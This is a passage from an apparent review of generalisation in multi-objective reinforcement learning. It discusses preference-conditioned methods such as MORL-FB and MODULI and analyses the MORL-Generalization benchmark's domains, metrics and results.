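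The versions agree if the weights still select the right policies, but in a new environment they can select the wrong ones. Suppose the robot's fast gait keeps slipping on the new floor, so the robot spends much of each episode lying still with its motors idle. The gait meant for speed now has the value vector (4, 7), and the one meant for economy has (7, 4). The set of value vectors is the same as before, so the NHGR is still 0.67 and the EUGR is still 0.78. But a user who enters a speed weight of 0.75 gets the gait that is now slower, with a utility of 4.75 instead of 6.25, and the economy-minded user loses just as much. The stricter version's average utility is therefore 5 instead of 6, or 65% of the best front's average.

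The EUGRs that Teoh and colleagues published use the version with the maximum. They therefore measure what users could get if they tried the available policies on the new floor before choosing one, which may be more than they would get by entering their weights and letting the robot run.

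## Tests with preferences left out of training

The preference weights a user enters may select the wrong policy in a new environment, or in the training environment if the agent never trained on those weights. Tests of the second, easier problem keep the environment fixed and differ mainly in how far the new weights are from those used in training.

### How one network covers many weights

An agent that takes the weights as an input trains on a limited number of weightings and relies on its neural network to generalise to the rest. Friedman and Fontaine (2018), in *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this on a very simple task. A particle had to travel 90 units along a line, with one penalty for time and another for fuel. The agent stored extra copies of every step, each with different random weights and the reward recalculated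 for those weights. After training, a higher weight on time made the particle arrive sooner and use more fuel.

The agent's behaviour was close to optimal, with some systematic differences. When fuel matters, the best plan is to accelerate hard, coast and then brake hard, but the agent saved fuel by accelerating more gently. With all the weight on fuel, the best plan is to stay still, but the agent kept up a small acceleration and never reached the goal. This weighting is at the edge of the range, so the network had training examples on only one side of it.

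Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, introduced the Envelope method, which shares discoveries between weightings during training. Its network estimates a value vector $\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w})$ for each action and weighting. After a step with reward $\mathbf{r}$ that leads to state $s'$, the training target is:

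$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s',a^{*},\mathbf{w}^{*}), \qquad (a^{*},\mathbf{w}^{*}) \in \arg\max_{a',\,\mathbf{w}'}\ \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{Q}(s',a',\mathbf{w}')$$

The maximum covers other weightings $\mathbf{w}'$ as well as actions. Suppose the best continuation found for the Hopper while training with a speed weight of 0.9 is worth (4, 3), but training with equal weights has produced one worth (7, 6). The second is also better at a speed weight of 0.9, with a utility of 6.9 instead of 3.9, so Envelope uses it immediately. A method that uses only the current weighting would have to find it again. In the paper's experiments on Super Mario Bros., Envelope achieved roughly twice the average utility of such a method.

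Both of these agents were trained on weights drawn from the whole range, so a test weighting might be new to the agent but was surrounded by similar training weightings. The same is true of PD-MORL, a later method by Basaklar, Gumussoy and Ogras. It trains a single network on uniformly drawn weights and uses a measure of how closely each value vector aligns with them.

Filling gaps is harder where the best policy changes abruptly. In the earlier Hopper example, the best policy switches from Lope to Sprint at a speed weight of 0.625. Near that point, a network that varies smoothly with the preference weights may produce a mixture of the two, which could be a worse gait than either. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that a single policy network does not handle conflicting weightings well. They use a second network to generate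 the parameters of a separate policy for each weighting. These parameters can make training unstable, so the method blends them with parameters shared by all weightings. This method, too, draws its training weights uniformly.

### When training neglects some weights

An agent can fail to cover the full range of preferences even if its designers intend it to. Some methods relabel past experience, replacing the preference weights the agent was pursuing with weights that match the trade-off it achieved. For example, if a Hopper tries to balance speed and energy but falls after a short shuffle, the shuffle becomes a training example for whichever weights match its rewards.

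*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* reports that hindsight relabelling harmed 19 of 36 combinations of algorithm and task, and helped only one. Relabelling concentrated training on the few trade-offs the agent had happened to produce. As a result, utility was more than 10% below the ordinary agent's at 69% of weightings. Mixing three parts original weights with one part achieved trade-off reduced this share to 6%, and 16 of the 19 harmed combinations recovered. Relabelling had added copies to the original examples without replacing them, so making some weights rarer in training was apparently enough to cause the damage.

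Earlier in 2026, *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Shianifar, Schukat and Mason) had reported large gains from relabelling with CAPQL, one of the same algorithms. On a simulated humanoid, expected utility rose from 323 to 1,613. Relabelling evidently helps in some cases, but the broader study suggests that these cases are unusual.

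### MORL-FB: training on three or four weightings

Chen and colleagues restricted the training weights on purpose when they tested their method, MORL-FB, which they published in April 2026. The method borrows from reward-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns where its actions lead before anyone tells it what to value. The central quantity is the successor measure $M^{\pi}(s,a,s',a')$. This is the discounted number of times the agent can expect to be in state $s'$ and take action $a'$, if it starts with action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. Multiplying these visits by any reward function $R$ gives the value of the starting action:

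$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} M^{\pi}(s,a,s',a')\,R(s',a')$$

A robot has far too many states to list, so two neural networks approximate $M$ as a product, $\mathbf{F}(s,a,\mathbf{z})^{\top}\mathbf{B}(s',a')$. The value then simplifies to:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbf{F}(s,a,\mathbf{z})^{\top}\mathbf{z}, \qquad \mathbf{z} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{B}(s',a')\,R(s',a')\big]$$

The vector $\mathbf{z}$, typically a few hundred numbers long, summarises the reward function and determines which policy the agent follows. When a user enters weights, the agent calculates the weighted reward for a large sample of stored steps, averages over the sample to get $\mathbf{z}$, and follows the corresponding policy. Successor features work similarly, except that the designers choose the features instead of the agent learning them.

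Chen and colleagues made two main changes to adapt this approach to MORL. First, during training, MORL-FB calculates $\mathbf{z}$ from a random batch of stored steps for a sampled weighting. Each batch gives a slightly different $\mathbf{z}$, so the agent also trains on reward functions close to the one requested. Second, MORL-FB adds a training term that uses the actual rewards. On Ant, a four-legged robot with two speed objectives and an energy objective, average utility was 3,430 with both changes, 1,230 without the first and −1,010 without the second.

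In the generalisation test, the agents trained only on weightings that put all the weight on one objective and on the weighting that treats all objectives equally. That makes three weightings for a task with two objectives and four for one with three. They were then tested on the whole range of weights. The other two methods were PD-MORL and Q-Pensieve, which reuses saved copies of its earlier value networks. The table compares the results with those of agents trained on the whole range.

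| Task | Method | Utility, trained on all weights | Utility, trained on few weights | Change in utility | Change in hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 3 objectives | MORL-FB | 2,360 | 2,260 | −4% | +1% |
| | PD-MORL | 1,290 | 1,050 | −19% | −34% |
| | Q-Pensieve | 1,820 | 1,720 | −5% | −30% |
| Ant, 3 objectives | MORL-FB | 3,430 | 3,110 | −9% | −24% |
| | PD-MORL | 1,290 | 1,690 | +31% | −10% |
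| | Q-Pensieve | 1,810 | 490 | −73% | −80% |
| Humanoid, 2 objectives | MORL-FB | 813 | 819 | +1% | +5% |
| | PD-MORL | −5 | −4 | near zero in both | 0% |
| | Q-Pensieve | 451 | 451 | 0% | 0% |

The Hopper results support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that MORL-FB lost very little when some preferences were left out of training, while the other two methods declined notably. The results on the other tasks are less clear. On Ant, MORL-FB lost about a quarter of its hypervolume, and PD-MORL gained utility. On Humanoid, PD-MORL already performed too poorly to show a decline, and Q-Pensieve's published averages were identical to the last digit with full and restricted preferences, which would be a strange coincidence for separately trained agents. MORL-FB still had the highest utility and hypervolume on all three tasks when preferences were restricted.

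The size of MORL-FB's losses is uncertain. The paper gives the standard version a utility of 3,430 on Ant in this comparison but 3,770 or 3,930 elsewhere, so the fall to 3,110 could be from 9% to 21%. The comparison also used PD-MORL without its optional pre-training, which needs a lot of extra data. With that pre-training and the full range of weights, PD-MORL had a utility of 3,590 on Ant, slightly above MORL-FB's 3,430.

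This tests interpolation across large gaps. Every possible weighting is a mixture of the single-objective weightings, which the agents had practised, so none falls outside the training range. An agent can still have a good average over the range while performing badly on some weightings. Chen and colleagues checked the worst tenth of 500 weightings for agents trained on the whole range. On HalfCheetah, MORL-FB averaged 7,124 on the worst tenth, compared with 7,690 overall. On the two-legged Walker2d, the worst tenth averaged 2,304, which is higher than the overall average of 1,870, so the two figures can't come from the same runs. The same check would be more informative for the agents with restricted training.

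### Adding an objective after training

MORL-FB can also accept objectives that were absent from training. Someone must specify the new reward and calculate it for the stored steps, which gives a new $\mathbf{z}$ without further training. Chen and colleagues trained an agent on a Hopper with rewards for speed and energy, then added a reward for jumping height. The agent's utility was 1,770, about 75% of what MORL-FB achieved when it trained on all three objectives. With vertical speed as a fourth objective, its utility was 1,590.

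This test goes further than changing the weights, but a robot that hops forward quickly also has to stay upright and leave the ground, so it may collect much of the height reward anyway. A useful comparison would be to give the same agent only its original two rewards and score it on all three. The published comparison is with the unmodified reward-free method, which had a utility of only 20 but had also failed on the ordinary three-objective Hopper.

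### MODULI: recordings with missing preferences

An agent that learns offline has only recordings of earlier behaviour. It can recalculate the recorded rewards for new weights, but the recordings may contain few examples of behaviour that suits those weights. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MODULI* with recordings from six simulated robot tasks, five with two objectives and one with three. They sorted the recorded runs by the weight on the first objective and made two versions of the data, each with 30% of the runs deleted. One version has three evenly spaced gaps in the sorted list, so an agent has to interpolate. The other lacks 15% of the runs at each end, so an agent has to extrapolate.

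MODULI is a diffusion model, like many image generators. It starts with random noise and removes it in steps until it has a plausible sequence of future states for the robot. The weights and a target return guide this process. A separate network then predicts the action that would take the robot from its current state to the next one in the sequence.

No robot can reach the highest recorded speed and the lowest recorded energy use in the same run, so the target return cannot simply combine the two records. MODULI therefore scales each run's returns by those of runs with similar weights. The maximum target then corresponds to the best returns recorded for similar weights.

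Yuan and colleagues found that for missing weights, the planner tended to copy the nearest behaviour in its data. They added a mechanism called sliding guidance. A second network learns how the planner's noise estimate $\epsilon$ changes as the weights change, by comparing estimates at slightly higher and slightly lower weights. When a user enters missing weights $\mathbf{w}$, MODULI starts from the nearest covered weights $\mathbf{w}_{0}$ and continues in the same direction:

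$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(\mathbf{w}_{0}) + (\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}_{0})\,\epsilon'$$

Here $\epsilon'$ is the second network's estimate of the change per unit of weight. For example, if the recordings stop at a speed weight of 0.85 and the user asks for 0.95, MODULI takes its estimate at 0.85 and adds a tenth of $\epsilon'$ at every step of noise removal. This is linear extrapolation, so it should work best when behaviour changes steadily. If the best policy beyond 0.85 is a completely different gait, the method cannot predict that.

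To measure performance in the missing regions, Yuan and colleagues trained a predictor on the complete recordings and calculated the average squared distance between the agent's returns and the predicted best. They call this the return deviation, and lower is better. The table compares MODULI with MORvS, a simpler network that predicts actions directly from the state, weights and target return. The recordings came from expert policies.

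| Task | MODULI, gaps | MODULI, ends missing | MORvS, gaps | MORvS, ends missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 140 | 250 | 160 | 370 |
| HalfCheetah | 70 | 170 | 100 | 290 |
| Hopper | 220 | 2,420 | 1,100 | 1,370 |
| Swimmer | 6 | 10 | 16 | 39 |
| Walker2d | 150 | 280 | 650 | 1,450 |
| Hopper, 3 objectives | 1,280 | 2,380 | 1,600 | 2,240 |

Both methods produced larger deviations on every task when preferences were missing from the ends of the range (extrapolation) than when they were missing from inside it (interpolation). This is the clearest evidence that missing preferences are harder to handle at the ends, although the ends also contain the most extreme behaviour, which might be harder to reproduce anyway. MODULI did better than MORvS on all six tasks when the recordings had gaps inside the range. When the ends were missing, it did better on four tasks and worse on both versions of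 Hopper.

MODULI's results look better when measured by hypervolume. With the ends missing, its hypervolume was within 3% of its score with complete expert recordings on five tasks and within 6% on the sixth. But hypervolume covers all weights, most of which were still in the data, so it only roughly measures performance in the missing regions. In a separate comparison on nine sets of recordings with missing ends, sliding guidance improved both hypervolume and return deviation in most cases. Yuan and colleagues describe the effect modestly, saying MODULI can "slightly extend" the front on both sides.

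### New utilities that arrive one after another

The tests so far used linear utilities. *Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent whose user keeps switching to new utility functions, which may be non-linear. For example, a commuter may want a minimum level of comfort before caring about speed, and then drop that requirement in an emergency. The agent trains on each utility for a fixed time, doesn't know which will come next, and can't store a separate policy for each.

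The method turns the utility function into a grid of numbers by averaging the utility over each cell. Two objectives with three cells per side, for example, give nine numbers. The method then multiplies some of the policy network's parameters by these numbers, which lie between 0 and 1. Similar utility functions therefore use similar parts of the network, so the agent can reuse what it learned for them when it is given an unfamiliar one.

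Deschamps and colleagues generated random utilities for training and others for testing, all chosen so that more of an objective never makes the user worse off. The table gives average utility on the test set at the end of training. Plain EUPG, the algorithm their method builds on, trains on the utilities in turn without taking them as input. EWC and XdG are general techniques for reducing forgetting.

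| Environment | Plain EUPG | With EWC | With XdG | With soft masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 0.420 | not tested | not tested | 0.460 |
| Four Room | 0.514 | 0.584 | 0.638 | 0.768 |
| Minecart | 0.832 | 0.781 | 0.839 | 0.871 |
| Fruit Tree Navigation | 0.269 | 0.380 | 0.265 | 0.270 |

Soft masking clearly helped in Four Room, where the agent collects three types of object in a small maze. Part of its advantage may come simply from receiving a description of the new utility, while plain EUPG has to apply the same policy to every utility. In Fruit Tree Navigation, where the agent chooses a path to one of many fruits, all four agents settled on one behaviour early and stayed with it.

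Forward transfer, a common measure, did not reveal this. The paper's version is the average utility on later tasks before the agent trains on them. Utilities here are never negative, so an agent that learns nothing new can still have a positive score, and all four did. Deschamps and colleagues found it more informative to compare test utility at the end of training with its average during training. For soft masking, test utility rose from an average of 0.642 to a final 0.768 in Four Room but stayed at 0.270 in Fruit Tree Navigation.

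The test utilities were new but not unusual, because they came from the same random process as the training ones. They were probably not mixtures of the training utilities. With three objectives, describing a utility on a grid with even five cells per side takes 125 numbers, so the 20 training utilities in Four Room could cover only a small part of that space. Calling the test interpolation would therefore be misleading, though it did not deliberately target extreme preferences.

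### Why a new floor is harder than a new weighting

All these experiments kept the dynamics fixed, so the agent can use a single hop as correct training data for every user with linear preferences by recalculating its reward. It cannot calculate what the same hop would have done on ice without a model of the dynamics on ice.

The agents also depend on the dynamics they were trained on. MORL-FB's forward network predicts where actions lead on the floor used in training, and changing $\mathbf{z}$ doesn't correct those predictions for a different floor. MODULI plans a sequence of states that the recorded robot could reach, then chooses actions that would have produced them. If the robot's leg becomes heavier, the plan may be impossible and the actions may be wrong. The guarantees for successor features also assume that the dynamics stay the same.

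New preferences are also easier to handle than new environments because the user normally states them. A robot may have to work out for itself that the floor is slippery, and none of these tests measured that ability. The benchmark by Teoh and colleagues includes new goal weights only in its maze task, LavaGrid.

Q-Pensieve lost 73% of its utility on Ant when only the preference weights were new. Had the floor changed too, the test could not have separated this weakness from trouble handling the new floor. MORL-FB lost only 4% of its utility on Hopper with new weights, but that result can't be used to estimate how much it would lose if the floor became slippery.

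## The main benchmark: design and results

Tests with new preference weights don't change the environment. The main evidence on what happens when the environment changes comes from the MORL-Generalization benchmark of Teoh and colleagues, which has 40 test settings across six families of environments, called domains. By interquartile mean, the best agent in each domain achieved between 7% and 66% of the hypervolume that specialist agents had shown to be attainable. These scores are low, but the benchmark's design makes it hard to tell how much of the shortfall is due to the environments being unfamiliar.

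### Six domains

| Domain | Objectives | What varies between episodes | Test settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | Safe landing, stability, main-engine fuel, side-engine fuel | Gravity, wind, turbulence, power of the main and side engines, starting position | 8 |
| Hopper | Forward speed, torso height, energy | Four body masses, damping of three joints, floor friction | 6 |
| HalfCheetah | Forward speed, energy | Seven body masses, floor friction | 5 |
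| Humanoid | Forward speed, energy | 13 body masses, 17 joint dampings | 5 |
| Super Mario Bros. | Moving forward, coins, game score | Which of 32 stages the agent plays | 8 |
| LavaGrid | Avoiding lava, finishing quickly | Starting position, layout of lava and goals, weight of each goal | 8 |

LunarLander is the simplest of the six, and Teoh and colleagues recommend it as the first test for a new algorithm. Its test settings are a default, six that each focus on one difficulty, and one called Hard that combines them. The middle column of numbers below gives each parameter's value in the single-difficulty setting that changes it.

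| LunarLander parameter | Default | In its own test | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | −10 | −13 | −12 |
| Wind power | 15 | 20 | 17 |
| Turbulence | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Main-engine power | 13 | 10 | 12 |
| Side-engine power | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Horizontal start | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.4 |

Every value in the Hard setting is closer to the default than the value in the corresponding single test, so Hard combines moderate difficulties. The starting height parameter can vary, but it is the same in all eight test settings.

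The Hopper's settings are more extreme:

| Hopper parameter | Default | Light | Heavy | Slippery | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torso mass | 3.7 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| Thigh mass | 4.0 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| Shin mass | 2.8 | 0.3 | 8.5 | 2.8 | 9.0 |
| Foot mass | 5.3 | 0.7 | 10.0 | 5.3 | 0.1 |
| Joint damping | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Floor friction | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

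A sixth setting, Low Damping, reduces the damping to 0.1 and leaves everything else at its default. The Hard robot has about the same total mass as the default one, but nearly all of it is in the thigh and shin. It also has loose joints and stands on a floor with a tenth of the usual friction.

HalfCheetah, a running robot that moves in a vertical plane, has similar settings but none for damping. In the Heavy setting, each leg segment has a mass of 9.5, 6 to 11 times the default. In the Light setting, each has a mass of 0.1. The Hard setting combines the heavy back leg with the light front leg and cuts friction from 0.4 to 0.1.

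Humanoid has default, light, heavy, low-damping and hard settings, but the published values appear to contain a mistake. The Low Damping column is identical to the Default column in all 30 parameters, while the Light and Heavy robots have five times as much damping in every joint. Since the Hopper's light and heavy settings change only the masses, the default humanoid probably has the higher damping too, and its column is misprinted. If the table is right, Humanoid has only four different test settings, and one of them counts twice.

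In Super Mario Bros., unlike in the robot environments, the agent sees images of the screen and the physics stays the same. The test stages are 1-2, 3-2, 3-3, 4-3, 5-2, 5-3, 7-3 and 8-1, where the first number is the game's world and the second is the level. Only 3-3 was absent from training.

Teoh and colleagues created LavaGrid for the benchmark. The agent moves around an 11 by 11 grid and must collect three coloured goals. It gets one penalty whenever it touches lava and another for every step, so it must choose between short, dangerous routes and long, safe ones. Each goal has its own reward weight, which the agent can see. In the Maze test, for example, the blue goal has a weight of 0.90 and the other two have 0.05 each, whereas all three count equally in Islands. These goal weights are part of the environment and separate from the user's weights on lava and time. During training, the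 program placed the agent, the goals and a random number of lava squares at random. For testing, Teoh and colleagues designed eight layouts by hand, including a snake, a smiley face, a checkerboard and a labyrinth.

### Training and testing

All agents trained with domain randomisation. Shared random seeds gave every algorithm the same order of environments. Training lasted 3 million steps on LunarLander, Hopper and Super Mario Bros., 5 million on HalfCheetah and LavaGrid, and 10 million on Humanoid. Each algorithm trained five times per domain, with a different seed each time.

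The robots and the spacecraft can't observe their own masses, the friction or the gravity. Teoh and colleagues therefore gave these agents a short history, consisting of the two previous states and actions as well as the current state:

$$(s_{t-2},\ a_{t-2},\ s_{t-1},\ a_{t-1},\ s_{t})$$

In the first steps of an episode, zeros and copies of the initial state fill the gaps in the history. The Mario and LavaGrid agents had no history. A LavaGrid agent sees the whole grid, and Teoh and colleagues argue that each Mario image contains enough information to choose the best action.

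Within each domain, all algorithms used networks of the same size. The networks had four hidden layers of 256 units, except in Super Mario Bros., where an image-processing network fed into two layers of 512 units. Algorithms that learn from stored experience could keep the last million steps, or the last 100,000 in Super Mario Bros., where each step includes images.

At regular points in training, the experimenters ran each agent for 100 episodes across the test settings, or 32 for Super Mario Bros. to keep each run under 72 hours. If those 32 episodes were divided equally among the eight stages, each stage had only four. Four episodes can easily miss part of the front that an agent can reach, so some of the Mario scores may be too low.

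### The algorithms

Teoh and colleagues tested eight MORL algorithms, taking their code from the library of Felten and colleagues.

| Algorithm | How it works |
|---|---|
| PCN | Trains one network to imitate its own best past episodes, given the returns that the user wants |
| CAPQL | Trains one network for all preference weights, using a multi-objective version of the single-reward algorithm SAC |
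| PGMORL | Evolves a population of policies and predicts which of them to train next, and with which weights |
| Envelope | Trains one network for all weights and shares discoveries between weightings |
| GPI-LS | Trains at the corner weights that promise the largest gains, and combines what it has learned through generalised policy improvement |
| GPI-PD | Adds a learned model of the environment to GPI-LS, to generate extra practice |
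| MORL/D SB | Trains a population of policies, each with its own weights, on a shared store of experience |
| MORL/D SB+PSA | Does the same, but adjusts the weights during training to spread the policies along the front |

Only PCN and GPI-LS ran in all six domains. Envelope requires a finite list of actions, such as the buttons in a video game, so it can't control the three robots. CAPQL and PGMORL require continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, so they ran only on the robots. The two versions of MORL/D keep many networks at once, which would have required too much memory with the image-processing networks used in Super Mario Bros. Teoh and colleagues ran GPI-PD only on LunarLander and Hopper. In the other domains, its model of the environment became inaccurate so quickly that the model generated no practice, which made GPI-PD equivalent to GPI-LS.

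They also ran SAC with a single fixed reward, to check that the objectives really conflict.

### The scores

| Domain | Leading algorithm | NHGR, interquartile mean | EUGR, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | GPI-LS | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Hopper | MORL/D SB+PSA | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Humanoid | MORL/D SB | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| LavaGrid | MORL/D SB | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| HalfCheetah | MORL/D SB+PSA | 0.28 | 0.20 |
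| Super Mario Bros. | GPI-LS | 0.07 | 0.47 |

No agent came close to the ideal score of 1 on either ratio in any domain. The best result for users was on Hopper, where those who could choose the best of the agent's policies in each setting would get 80% of the average utility available. The EUGR for LavaGrid means little because all the average utilities there were negative.

Teoh and colleagues attribute the lower scores on HalfCheetah and Humanoid to their higher-dimensional state spaces. Complexity can't be the whole explanation, because Humanoid scores higher than HalfCheetah even though it is the more complex robot and varies in 30 parameters rather than 8. Scores from different domains are also hard to compare because each depends on how good the specialists were.

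The mean NHGRs of all eight algorithms show how much the ranking depends on the domain:

| Algorithm | LunarLander | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Humanoid | Mario | LavaGrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCN | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| CAPQL | – | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.31 | – | – |
| PGMORL | – | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Envelope | 0.18 | – | – | – | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| GPI-LS | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
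| GPI-PD | 0.45 | 0.37 | – | – | – | – |
| MORL/D SB | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.44 | – | 0.37 |
| MORL/D SB+PSA | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.43 | – | 0.27 |

GPI-LS was the best algorithm on LunarLander and almost the worst on Humanoid. CAPQL was second on Hopper but tied for last on HalfCheetah, even though the two domains have the same kind of observations and the same number of varying parameters. Testing in only one domain could therefore have led to very different conclusions about which algorithm generalises best, depending on the domain chosen.

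The two versions of MORL/D took the top two places on HalfCheetah, Humanoid and LavaGrid, tied for second on LunarLander, and came first and third on Hopper. Teoh and colleagues call them the most consistent and suggest that future work build on them. It is less clear which version is better. The plain version led by 0.10 on LavaGrid, but both versions' scores had standard deviations above 0.2 over five runs, so the difference could easily be chance. MORL/D SB+PSA's lead of 0.04 over CAPQL on Hopper could also easily be chance. GPI-LS's lead of 0.09 on LunarLander is better supported, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.07.

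### The Mario stage left out of training

Stage 3-3 of Super Mario Bros. is the benchmark's only deliberate test in an environment excluded from training. Teoh and colleagues chose it because it combines visual features of stages 3-2, 4-3 and 5-3, which the agents had trained on. Agents that had learned general rules, such as jumping when a gap appears, should be able to apply them there, but agents that had memorised a sequence of moves for each stage should fail.

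The agents' NHGRs on stage 3-3 were negligible, and Teoh and colleagues conclude that the agents had probably memorised the stages. However, agents that had learned very little would also be expected to score this low. Agents that had memorised the practised stages should at least do well on them, but most of those scores were close to zero too. Memorisation is a more plausible explanation for the few fairly good results behind the ordinary mean of GPI-LS, which probably came from practised stages.

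NHGR is also a coarse measure here, since an agent that ran halfway through the stage without collecting enough coins could score the same as one that died at the first obstacle. The distance covered on stage 3-3 would have been more informative. Because only one stage was excluded, the result may also partly reflect peculiarities of that stage. A stronger test would exclude several stages from training, repeat the training with a different set excluded, and compare each stage's scores with and without training on it.

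### Wandering in the LavaGrid

To find out why the LavaGrid scores were low, Teoh and colleagues recorded how often agents visited each square of the Room layout under three different weightings of the lava and time penalties. They compared a generalist with a specialist trained for that layout. The specialist consistently took the best routes, while the generalist wandered at random in areas that overlapped with the three goals.

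This generalist was MORL/D SB, which had the highest score of any algorithm in LavaGrid. If its behaviour in the Room is typical, an agent can get an NHGR of 0.37 largely by wandering until it happens to find the goals. Teoh and colleagues similarly say its score is above zero because the agent reaches the goals and far below 1 because it incurs heavy penalties on the way. An agent that walks at random is also a poor test of trade-offs, since it is hardly choosing between short routes and safe ones.

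The specialist used GPI-LS and the generalist used MORL/D SB, so some of the difference in behaviour could come from the algorithms rather than the training. Testing a MORL/D specialist in the same room would have shown whether it did. The scores suggest that training on many layouts was at least part of the problem, because GPI-LS, which navigated well as a specialist, had an NHGR of only 0.02 as a generalist.

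### How unfamiliar the test settings were

*How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a strict definition of zero-shot, which allows no overlap between training and test contexts. Of the benchmark's 40 test settings, only Mario stage 3-3 meets this definition by design. The other seven Mario stages were used in training. For the robots and the spacecraft, Teoh and colleagues chose test values from the boundaries of the parameter ranges whenever possible, so the training program could have drawn values very close to them.

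In LavaGrid, the training program could have generated the smiley face, but the three goals alone can be placed in hundreds of thousands of ways, and adding lava allows far more layouts. Training lasted 5 million steps, with at most 256 steps per episode. Even if agents finished every episode in 20 steps, they would have seen only 250,000 layouts, so all eight test layouts were almost certainly new to them. The test layouts were also unusual, since randomly scattered lava rarely forms a labyrinth. LavaGrid is probably the benchmark's best test of unfamiliar starting conditions, although its goal weights also vary.

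The robots also combine settings that would rarely occur together in training. The paper doesn't give the training ranges, but suppose each parameter ranges from its lowest to its highest test value and is drawn independently. Friction would then fall in the slipperiest tenth of its range in one episode in ten. The Hard Hopper has extreme values for all four masses, the friction and at least two of the joints. The chance of drawing all seven in the outermost tenth of their ranges, on the same side as the Hard robot, is one in ten million. Training lasted only 3 million steps, so it almost certainly never included such a robot. The Hard setting therefore tests whether the agent can cope with a new combination of values that it has met separately.

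Under the same assumptions, even the default HalfCheetah was rare in training. Its total mass is 13.6, while the training average would be about 34, because the default leg masses are near the bottom of a range that extends to 9.5. Only about one training robot in 700 would be as light as the default. HalfCheetah episodes don't end early if the robot falls, so 5 million steps make 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, and about seven of these would have involved a robot that light. The default Hopper, by contrast, has a mass of 15.8, fairly close to the training average of about 19.

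The GPI-LS generalist covered only 26% of the attainable volume on the default HalfCheetah, but it had trained mostly on much heavier robots. The default robot may therefore have been an unusual case for the agent, so the low score doesn't necessarily mean that it failed to learn even the typical case.

None of the robots' test settings is known to be outside the training range, so apart from the one Mario stage, the benchmark provides little evidence about extrapolation. Single-reward research often separates interpolation from extrapolation more carefully. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026), for example, tests them on separate sets of contexts. The MORL benchmark could do the same without new software, by training on a narrower range of friction and masses and keeping the current test settings.

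### Learning many environments or transferring to new ones

Suppose a generalist's NHGR in new contexts is 0.3. If it also scores 0.3 in its training contexts, it transfers everything it has learned, but it never learned to handle so many contexts at once. If it scores 0.9 in its training contexts, it learned them well, but most of that skill failed to transfer. The 0.3 alone therefore doesn't show whether the agent needs better training or help with unfamiliar conditions.

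Teoh and colleagues report scores for the test settings but don't compare them with scores for a sample of training contexts. NHGR is based on comparing a generalist with specialists, which have the advantage of training only in the context where they are tested. Some loss is therefore expected simply because the generalist trains across many contexts. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that agents trained on a range of related environments often have suboptimal solutions for individual ones. This can happen even in environments the agent has trained in.

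The two reasons can be partly separated in Super Mario Bros., where the first clearly matters. Seven of the eight test stages were also used in training, so this domain's score, the lowest in the benchmark, mainly reflects performance on familiar environments. Even if GPI-LS scored about zero on stage 3-3, the one unseen stage, its mean on the other seven was only about 0.14. The agents had 3 million steps to learn 31 stages, or about 97,000 steps per stage on average. Episodes can last up to 2,000 steps, which allows fewer than 50 full-length attempts at each stage, or more if Mario dies early. Poor results on the training stages are unsurprising after so little practice.

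For the other domains, the published scores leave the question open. It would help considerably to measure the generalist's NHGR on a random sample of contexts from its training range, with new specialists to supply the best fronts, and to measure its score after much longer training. If longer training kept raising the score on training contexts but not on test settings, transfer would be the main problem.

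The learning algorithms' hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, can make a large difference in reinforcement learning and may also have lowered the scores. Training was so slow that Teoh and colleagues searched only near the values that Felten and colleagues had validated for single environments. Values that suit one environment may be poor for training on thousands, for example because the agent needs to learn more slowly from more varied experience. The published scores are therefore best read as what these algorithms achieve with little tuning, and Teoh and colleagues present them as a baseline for methods with no special provision for generalisation.

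### Later work

No newer NHGR scores for the six domains appear to have come out by December 2026. Researchers have instead reused parts of the benchmark for other purposes. *LEMUR* (2026), on learning from preference feedback, uses the benchmark's reference points to calculate raw hypervolume. Its results can rank methods within an environment but can't be compared with the published NHGRs. *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea of NHGR to language models that design electronic circuits, with each circuit problem in place of an environment.

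MORL algorithms have improved in single environments. Štafa and colleagues reported in August 2026 that Momba outperformed PGMORL, GPI-LS and other algorithms on most of their robot tasks, though GPI-LS trained for far fewer steps because longer runs would have taken too much time. *PRISM* (2026) builds on CAPQL to handle rewards that arrive only occasionally, and its tests use the standard versions of Hopper, HalfCheetah and two other robots. Better performance on the standard Hopper may or may not carry over to a heavy Hopper on a slippery floor. CAPQL's NHGR was 0.50 on one robot and 0.03 on another, which is a reason for caution.

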